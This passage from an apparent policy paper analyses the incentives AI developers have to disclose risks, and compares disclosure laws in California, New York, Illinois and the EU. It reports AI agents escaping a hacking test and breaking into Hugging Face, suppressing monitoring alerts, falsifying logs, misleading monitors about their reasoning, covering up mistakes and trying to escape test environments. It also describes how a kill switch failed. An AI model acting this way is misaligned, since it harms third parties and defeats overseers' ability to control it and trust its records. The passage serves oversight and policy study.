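Whistleblowers also raise the chance of detection. Suppose audits catch only 4% of false reports. With a fine of 400, a lying developer expects to pay 16, which is too little to deter it. If there is also a slightly more than 6% chance that an employee will speak up, the total chance of detection rises to 10% and the expected fine to 40, which is enough to deter lying. A developer can't easily rule out a 6% chance of someone speaking up when dozens of people have seen the test results.

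A version of the deterrence condition also applies to the employee, whose main cost is retaliation. Suppose she has an even chance of losing her job and $2 million in future earnings, so that reporting costs her $1 million on average. If half of such reports lead to a fine, the reward has to exceed $2 million for her to gain from reporting. That is only 0.5% of a $400 million fine. But if the statute caps the fine at $1 million, she would be better off keeping quiet even if the regulator gave her all of it. Reporting would then depend mainly on protection against retaliation. If protection cut the chance of reprisal to one in ten, a reward of a little over $400,000 would be enough. These chances are invented, and setting a real reward would require evidence on how often employers retaliate and how often reports succeed.

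Some employees will report out of conscience, without any reward. Paying for reports brings in reports from others, but may also attract weak or malicious claims that the regulator must investigate. An employee who expects a share of the fine might also wait for the offence to grow instead of raising the problem with her manager while it is small. A regulator can reduce both risks by paying only for original information that leads to a penalty, and by refusing to pay people who delayed reporting it.

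Outsiders can also enforce rules, as private litigants do under Proposition 65. Heyes points out that private lawsuits can backfire when an agency has forgiven a violation for a reason. The watch list works because firms that behave get a year of lenient treatment, and a private lawsuit during that year takes away that reward. An amnesty has the same weakness unless it binds everyone who might sue.

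### When an honest answer brings stricter rules

Audits and rewards make lying riskier, but telling the truth hurts a developer more than it seems to if the regulator uses this year's answer to tighten next year's requirements. In what economists call the *ratchet effect*, a firm hides good performance or bad news because the regulator would use it to demand more later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole gave the standard formal account in 1985.

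In the running example, suppose the system stays in use for two periods and the safeguard costs 40 in each. Once the regulator knows that the system is high-hazard, she will require the safeguard in both periods. Disclosure therefore costs the developer 80, so a one-off payment of 40 isn't enough and she has to pay 80. If she relies on fines instead, a fine of 400 now needs a 20% chance of detection, because the gain from a false report has doubled.

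There is also a risk that, if the regulator pays the 80 at once, a developer will take the money, install the safeguard for one period, then replace the system with a new one and again say nothing about it. She could instead pay 40 each period, but the developer would then have to trust her to make the second payment after she has learned what she wanted to know.

Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, study the ratchet effect in pollution control. In their model, a regulator sets a minimum amount of clean-up for a firm whose costs she doesn't know, and the firm also pays a tax on every unit it emits. A firm that can clean up cheaply would like to do more than the minimum to reduce its tax. But doing more reveals that its costs are low, and the regulator will then raise the minimum. If the extra clean-up would save the firm 10 this year but the higher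 minimum would cost it 15 in every later year, the firm will do only the minimum.

The regulator can still learn something by raising the tax, which makes hiding more expensive, and by starting with a lenient standard, so that more firms find it worthwhile to exceed it. She would learn more if she could commit in advance to tightening the standard by less than she will later want to. Without that commitment, low-cost firms whose costs are close to the dividing line keep quiet.

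Sweden provides a test of whether regulators use what firms reveal. Local authorities there set a separate limit for each industrial boiler on emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain. In 1992 the national government added a tax of 40 kronor per kilogram emitted, but only on large boilers, because the measuring equipment was too expensive for small ones. Ambec and Coria compared 516 taxed boilers with 223 that had only a local limit.

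| | Taxed boilers | Untaxed boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that authorities revised | 60% | 41% |
| Average time between revisions | 6.0 years | 6.7 years |

Authorities were still about 20% to 30% more likely to revise the limit for a taxed boiler than for an untaxed one after allowing for boiler size, industry and time since the last revision. They also revised limits more often for boilers whose emissions were well below them. It is less clear whether they tightened limits by more for taxed boilers. The first revision was about 40% more stringent for taxed boilers than for untaxed ones, but there was no reliable difference over all revisions. Among boilers already running when the tax began, those whose emissions had been furthest below their limits got noticeably stricter ones.

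This shows that a firm had some reason to fear emitting too little, but the study could not observe whether any firm held back as a result. The tax itself may not have been responsible. Taxed boilers had to report their emissions and untaxed ones didn't, so the authorities may simply have acted on better measurements. In an earlier version of the study, Ambec and Coria (2020) also found that about 20% of revisions for taxed boilers loosened the limit. There is weak evidence that authorities were more lenient with firms that had installed equipment to reduce emissions, perhaps to reward the investment.

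### What it costs to limit the regulator

A regulator can make a firm less afraid to disclose information by promising not to use it in certain ways, but each promise gives up some of the benefit the regulator wanted from the information.

The regulator could fix the dates on which she reviews her requirements and not change them in between. If the first review comes after one period, a high-hazard developer that discloses now loses 40 instead of 80, so a payment of 40 is enough to offset its loss. But its system runs for that first period without the safeguard, at a net cost to society of 90. Paying the developer another 40 would cost society far less, if she could check the claim and turn away low-hazard developers seeking the payment. Fixed dates make more sense for small adjustments like the Swedish ones, where a few years' delay does limited damage. She can add an exception for emergencies,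 but a developer with very bad news will expect her to use it.

A second promise is not to punish a firm on the basis of what it hands over. The EPA's amnesty did a version of this by setting the penalties for past failures to report, while leaving the agency free to regulate the chemicals. This removes the fear of an open-ended fine for reporting late. It does nothing about the 40, because the safeguard is a future requirement and not a punishment. The public gives up penalties that some firms deserved, and firms that reported on time see their slower competitors get off lightly. If amnesties are offered regularly, firms will wait for the next one. The protection must also cover only the firm's report, not the facts in it. Otherwise, a developer that learned of a coming investigation could file its most damaging documents first and prevent them from being used against it.

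The third promise is confidentiality, which helps when a developer is afraid of its competitors. The regulator can still require the safeguard, so outsiders keep that protection. But they lose the chance to avoid the product, other developers don't learn to look for the same fault, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether she acted on what she read. The EPA tried to limit these losses in its amnesty. A company could keep details secret only if it justified each claim of confidentiality when it filed. It also had to supply a second copy for the public with the secrets removed. If the chemical's name was secret, that copy had to describe the substance in general terms.

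## What AI developers know that regulators do not

The developer in the running example knows exactly which type of system it has built. Real AI developers know a great deal that officials don't, but they are often unsure how dangerous their own systems are. A disclosure rule can get them to share logs and test scores, but not an estimate of accident risk if nobody has made one.

| What the developer has | Is it hard evidence? | Could an outsider reproduce it? | Is the developer sure? |
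|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and records of their internal use | Yes | Only with access to the models | Of how it uses them, mostly; of how they will behave, no |
| Test results | Yes, though it can pick the best ones | Sometimes, for released models | Of the scores, but not of what they imply |
| Records of incidents and near misses | Yes, if the logs are complete | No, but an outsider can check the logs | Often not at first |
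| Knowledge of how strong its safeguards are | A failure is; a lack of failures proves little | Only with permission to attack them | No |
| Staff's own doubts | No, though staff may be able to point to records | No, but an outsider can ask them | Staff disagree |

### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders know least about models that developers haven't released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The public sees some of what such models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the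 public can't tell from a proof how well the model follows instructions.

Mills's sources say many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The two dozen sources are anonymous and too few to show how common the doubts are in either company. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. It added that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

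An unreleased model can do harm because developers use it for their own work, such as writing code, generating training data and evaluating other models. A faulty model could distort safety research or corrupt the training of its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers could reveal about such models and what disadvantages each kind of disclosure might have for them.

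| Subject | Example of what to disclose | What the developer would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Where internal models are well ahead of public ones | Rivals learn its research plans and may speed up their own |
| Use | Which tasks the models do, and for how long without human direction | Rivals learn its working methods; bad publicity |
| Safeguards | How it monitors the models and has tried to defeat the monitoring | Attackers learn the weak points |
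| Governance | Who may use the models, and what uses it forbids | Poor practices come to light |

Charnock and colleagues' solution is for developers to publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. If it could report only a few things, they would start with how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply to them, what bad behaviour the developer watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

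They admit that outsiders would struggle to check such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be held against them later. That seems optimistic, because the record deters lying only if somebody can find out that it is false, which is hardest when nobody outside the company can use the model. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

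### Test results and safeguards

Developers publish many test results, but outsiders often can't repeat the tests. OpenAI sometimes tests a model with its safeguards switched off, which its customers can't do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also found that companies often gave too little detail about their methods. None of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

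A developer can know how a model scored on a test without knowing whether it will behave the same way elsewhere. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

There is also no agreed way to turn test results into a probability of harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify most of the ways their systems might fail and estimate the chance of each. General-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for those methods to work without major changes. No real developer could supply the accident risks in the running example, 1% and 15%, with much confidence.

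Developers also learn about their safeguards from outsiders. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had built to block dangerous requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

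Some weaknesses appear only in use. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the training ran for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A week earlier, OpenAI could have honestly told a regulator that it had an automatic shut-off.

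### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates for OpenAI come from its own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
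| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to a hacking test and decide it needn't stop | |
| July 5–6 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI tells the maker of the software about the flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't notice | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19–20 | Staff investigate a new alert and find a link to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
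| July 21 | | OpenAI tells the public |

The public knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Law enforcement did too, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which says the company had reported the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says OpenAI found out its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had obtained, and learned that the credentials had already been cancelled.

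Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for about eight weeks. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. California's attorney general alleges that the company ignored or missed the signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. None of this shows that OpenAI knew about the break-in and hid it. Different parts of a large company can hold pieces of the evidence before anyone puts them together. Economic models leave this out when they treat the firm as one person who knows its type.

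It is less clear when officials learned of OpenAI's role. Two days after the announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, though a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. California's attorney general later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Neither his statement nor the spokesperson's gives a date.

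California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the claims. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

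OpenAI agents got into an Australian government website in June, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that ran it. The delay doesn't show how long OpenAI had known, because in September the company was still searching its records for incidents.

### What an outside investigator could check

OpenAI invited METR to study the Hugging Face incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack, findings that nobody could have reached from outside the company.

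The investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove almost any non-public information from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. When the investigators raised questions about what they had been given, OpenAI invited them back twice with more data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

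METR was also aware that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It says this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging developers.

Even complete records may not be entirely reliable. In about 7% of those METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the account of what they did. A log normally counts as hard evidence, but a developer could honestly hand over one that its own system had altered.

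### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main systematic measure of what AI companies disclose. Researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering its training data, its models and how people use them. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, they asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic. They then let companies respond to the scores.

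| | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All companies, 2023 | 37 |
| All companies, 2024 | 58 |
| All companies, 2025 | 40 |
| IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, 2025 | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, 2025 | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, 2025 | 15 |

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline. Stanford HAI cautions that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they made several of them harder to meet. The researchers also added companies that scored badly. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each, which the harder indicators might explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, and the scoring changes seem less likely to explain all of those losses.

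The index is also only a rough measure of safety disclosure, because a company gets one point for disclosing how much water it used in training, the same as for naming the outsiders who tested its model for risks. It counts only public disclosures, so a company that told regulators everything in confidence would get no credit for it.

Developers do volunteer some unflattering facts. They often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic reported in its card for Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task without escaping. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its records and disclosed three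 cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI said on September 16 that it would start reporting cases in which its models acted against human intentions, and it has disclosed six, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). The six include cases of models covering up mistakes and making up data.

### Reasons to say nothing

Competition gives developers a real reason to keep some information private. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from its agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. Publishing can also harm the public if it reveals that a company has moved a lot of computing power into automating its research and its rivals rush to do the same. But these are mostly reasons to report in confidence, and they don't justify withholding the information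 from a regulator who can protect it.

Developers can also have security reasons for not publishing what they know. A detailed description of a developer's monitoring could help attackers, or even a model trying to avoid being caught. It can also make sense to delay describing a flaw in public until other firms have fixed it.

Legal exposure is another reason for firms to withhold information, because even a confidential report can end up in court. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures, including its October announcement that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct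 and a court order changing how the company works, which could cost OpenAI far more.

Silence has legal risks too. The same complaint objects to OpenAI's lack of transparency. In June, Florida sued the company over ChatGPT and accused it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). A cautious lawyer might still advise saying little, because disclosure gives opponents evidence immediately, while silence causes trouble only if the facts come out some other way.

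The developer in the running example stays quiet because it fears tighter rules and would lose the 40 by disclosing. Charnock and colleagues expect that a company might attract regulators' attention by admitting how little human oversight its internal models get. But none of the 2026 cases shows a developer withholding a result for this reason, and some company leaders have called for restraint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. A company can support such limits and still not want to hand over a test result that would delay its own next model.

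Finally, a developer may not yet understand what happened. Fortune (2026) reports that in July OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, but gave no date. OpenAI published the report in August. METR says OpenAI's understanding of the incident was still changing while METR's researchers were there. In September Altman admitted that the company had not disclosed incidents as fast as it would have liked. He said it had to make sense of an enormous quantity of logs and work with the organisations affected. This is a good reason to delay an explanation, but a company can report that something has happened before it knows why.

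### What outsiders can infer from silence

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed bad news while several competitors said nothing, although unraveling is supposed to start with the firms that have good news. KQED reported that by late July the two companies were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Meta later said its systems had also broken into places without authorization.

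OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident, because the victim had already announced it and was investigating. Other admissions may have been more favorable to the company than they appeared. An escape rate of 1.5% in a test designed to provoke escapes could be lower than readers had feared, and publishing it shows that the company ran the test.

It is hard to tell why the other developers have not reported any escapes. They may have had none, they may not have looked, or they may have chosen not to say. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, which makes it less likely that the largest ones had nothing to disclose.

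A developer that stays silent may lose little, even if outsiders suspect it is hiding something. In the transparency index, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Unraveling would stop there, because a company that already looks average gains nothing by revealing more. A developer that has seen California use OpenAI's disclosures against OpenAI may also decide that disclosing information is riskier than looking secretive.

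Raw counts of incidents could make this worse. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* explains that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low failure rate produces a large total. At a rate of 1.5%, for example, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents. A developer that tests more will find more, and if the public judges companies by their totals, the one that tests least will look safest. California's figure of 80 has the same problem. It would be more informative if the state had asked every leading developer the same question, along with how many tests each had run and how hard those tests had pushed the models to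 misbehave.

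## Judging the laws on frontier AI developers

Four laws set, or will soon set, what the largest AI developers must tell officials without being asked. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties begin a year later. The European Union's AI Act covers models that developers offer in Europe, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with it.

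The three state laws share most of their wording: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute; New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They define a *frontier developer* as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish, and follow, a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer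 must report "critical safety incidents".

The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Signatories also submit a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the European AI Office, which supervises these models.

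| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a developer files nothing | It can release, at the risk of a fine | The same, plus $1,000 a day for not registering | The same as New York | It can release, but the Commission can investigate and restrict the model |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
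| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Who checks | The state reviews incident reports | The new office, with help from a university centre | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for most new models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
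| Protection for employees who report | Special rules for risk staff, general law for others | General law only | Special rules for risk staff, general law for others | EU whistleblower directive, for contracts under EU law |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They ask for little more than the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies. Signatories to the Code have to report much more, including the chain of events and the root cause. They also have to send updates at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

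### What a silent developer may still do

None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval before it releases a model, so the default is still permissive for the decision that matters most in the running example. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or require particular tests. SB 53 also doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that has failed the developer's own tests.

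The main constraint on a developer is its own framework. If the framework promises a safeguard for any system with more than a 5% chance of an accident, a high-hazard developer that releases its system without the safeguard has broken the law. If the framework promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the same release may be legal.

The states therefore fine developers for breaking promises but not for promising little, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks vague. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers (KQED, July 2026). Competition probably explains this better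 than SB 53 does, but the law does nothing to discourage it. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring large developers to describe their methods "in detail".

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The final version dropped this prohibition. Even with it, a developer could have said nothing and released its model, and the state would have had to prove afterwards that the risk was unreasonable.

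### Where the law does penalise silence

The AI Act contains one clear penalty default. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, and can argue that the model is an exception. If it says nothing or fails to persuade the Commission, the duties apply.

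This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information, and gives developers of low-hazard models a reason to disclose what they know. Suppose the duties cost 10 and a convincing case for an exception costs 4. A developer that can prove its model is low-hazard saves 6 by doing so, and the AI Office can be more suspicious of developers that don't.

In practice the inference is likely to be weak. A developer that wants an exception has to argue that its model is less capable than its size suggests, which it may not want customers to hear. Many of the largest developers had also accepted similar duties by signing the Code. A high-hazard developer can also accept the duties, as Adler's shippers accepted limited compensation. The presumption then brings the developer under supervision, but the AI Office still has to find out what the developer knows.

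Developers that stay outside the Code face a second penalty. They have to show by other means that they comply with the Act. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission warns that they may face "a larger number of requests for information" and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. The penalty fits the problem well because it increases with how much a developer leaves unexplained.

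The prospect of more requests from the AI Office didn't persuade Meta to sign the Code. Meta may have expected the requests to be less of a burden than the Code's commitments, or it may have had other objections. If the AI Office spent most of its time on the few companies outside the Code, the arrangement could also mislead it, because a signatory with a dangerous system would get less attention for having signed.

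New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. This looks like the harshest default of all, but the statement has to contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. At that rate a developer would take about 110 years to pay $40 million. New York may have stronger remedies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state can bring enforcement action against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson declined to say how.

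The New York rule could still become useful. The statement must include whatever information the new office requires, and the office can write rules that add reporting duties. Registration would be informative if the office asked every large developer how many tests it had run, which ones its models had failed and what it had done about the failures.

### Whether the fines deter

In the running example, a high-hazard developer gains 40 by hiding what it knows if its framework or public pressure would otherwise make it install the safeguard. The fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 40 to deter the developer from hiding it. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine in the EU. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's original fines, which the legislature later cut by nine-tenths.

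| Rule | Maximum fine ($ million) | Chance of detection needed to offset a gain of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | 1 | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | 1 | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | 3 | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York's original version, first violation | 10 | Even certainty is not enough |
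| New York's original version, later violation | 30 | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, developer with turnover of $1 billion | 30 | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, developer with turnover of $10 billion | 300 | More than 13% |

Only the European fine increases with the company's size, so it is the only one that can be large enough to influence a large developer. These fines are maximums, and a court or the Commission may impose much less.

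One act of concealment can break several rules. A developer that hides a failed test might leave it out of its release report, make a false statement about its risks and break its own framework. Those three violations could cost it $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. Violations can also accumulate over time. If a New York court counted every missing quarterly summary as a new violation, total penalties would pass $40 million with the fifteenth, after nearly four years. In California, they would take more than ten years to pass that amount.

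The laws also fail to set a higher maximum fine for a false statement than for a missing document, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that expects to pay the maximum either way might as well file a false statement that reassures the regulator.

Smaller frontier developers have to report critical incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't face these fines, because the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. A company can train a very capable model before it earns $500 million a year, especially if investors are paying for the computing power.

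Developers have more to fear from other laws. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it. At $2,500 per violation, the state would have to prove 16,000 violations against a single defendant to collect $40 million.

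The demand that OpenAI give up its profits could matter more, depending on which profits a court counts. Suppose a court took back the 40 that a developer saved by hiding a hazard and added a fine of 1. Concealment would still be more profitable than disclosure unless the chance of discovery was at least about 98%, because a developer that got caught would be only slightly worse off than an honest one. If the court took the whole 100 that the release earned, a 40% chance of discovery would be enough to deter concealment.

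Reputation could fill part of the gap, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. With a 50% chance of discovery and a fine of 1, honesty pays only if the developer expects to lose at least 79 in future business, which is most of what the release was worth.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, but that does little good when the fine is tiny. If they raised it from 10% to 90%, the expected fine for a first violation in New York would rise from $100,000 to $900,000. An employee's report matters more when it sets off a lawsuit or a public reaction. So a state that wants to rely on its own statute needs a larger fine, preferably one tied to revenue or to the gain from hiding the hazard.

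### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

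A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. The accident in the running example costs outsiders exactly $1 billion. Even if all of that were property damage, the accident would not exceed the threshold, and the developer might not have to report it.

According to KQED, California's law did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in because it covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests. The statute is a little broader. The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, needs no injury. The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. The state could have argued that the agents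 deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI could reasonably have answered that they exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody, or that the break-in didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had suppressed its monitoring alerts during ordinary internal use, which comes closer to the fourth kind. But the state keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI read the definition or how other developers read it.

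The break-in fits the European rules better, because the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the European rules have a different gap, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. KQED reported that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the reporting duty didn't apply.

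California has no quick way to fix its definition. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers. New York's office can write rules itself (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the way California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Two other states, for example, have already copied California's definition.

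In August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The company also called for stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security controls, as OpenAI's agents had done a week before the break-in. OpenAI had opposed California legislation in 2024, so its change of mind is significant. But a company that already pays for such monitoring loses little if its competitors have to pay for it too.

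### Whether the laws discourage testing

A duty to disclose test results can discourage a developer from testing, and parts of SB 53 create that incentive. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a developer that carries out no assessment has nothing to summarise. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so one that monitors its models less will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

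SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it assesses risks from both release and internal use, and the developer must do what the framework describes. The developer therefore can't openly refuse to test, but it can choose which tests to run. In the running example, a developer with that choice would prefer the test that misses half of all high-hazard systems, and SB 53 doesn't rule that out.

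In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline starts running earlier. A developer has 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until it fully understands what happened. This would have mattered in a case like OpenAI's, where some staff saw warning signs weeks before anyone connected them. Lawyers could still argue over whose knowledge counts as the company's. Neither state requires a developer to look for evidence of an incident, as a monitoring duty would.

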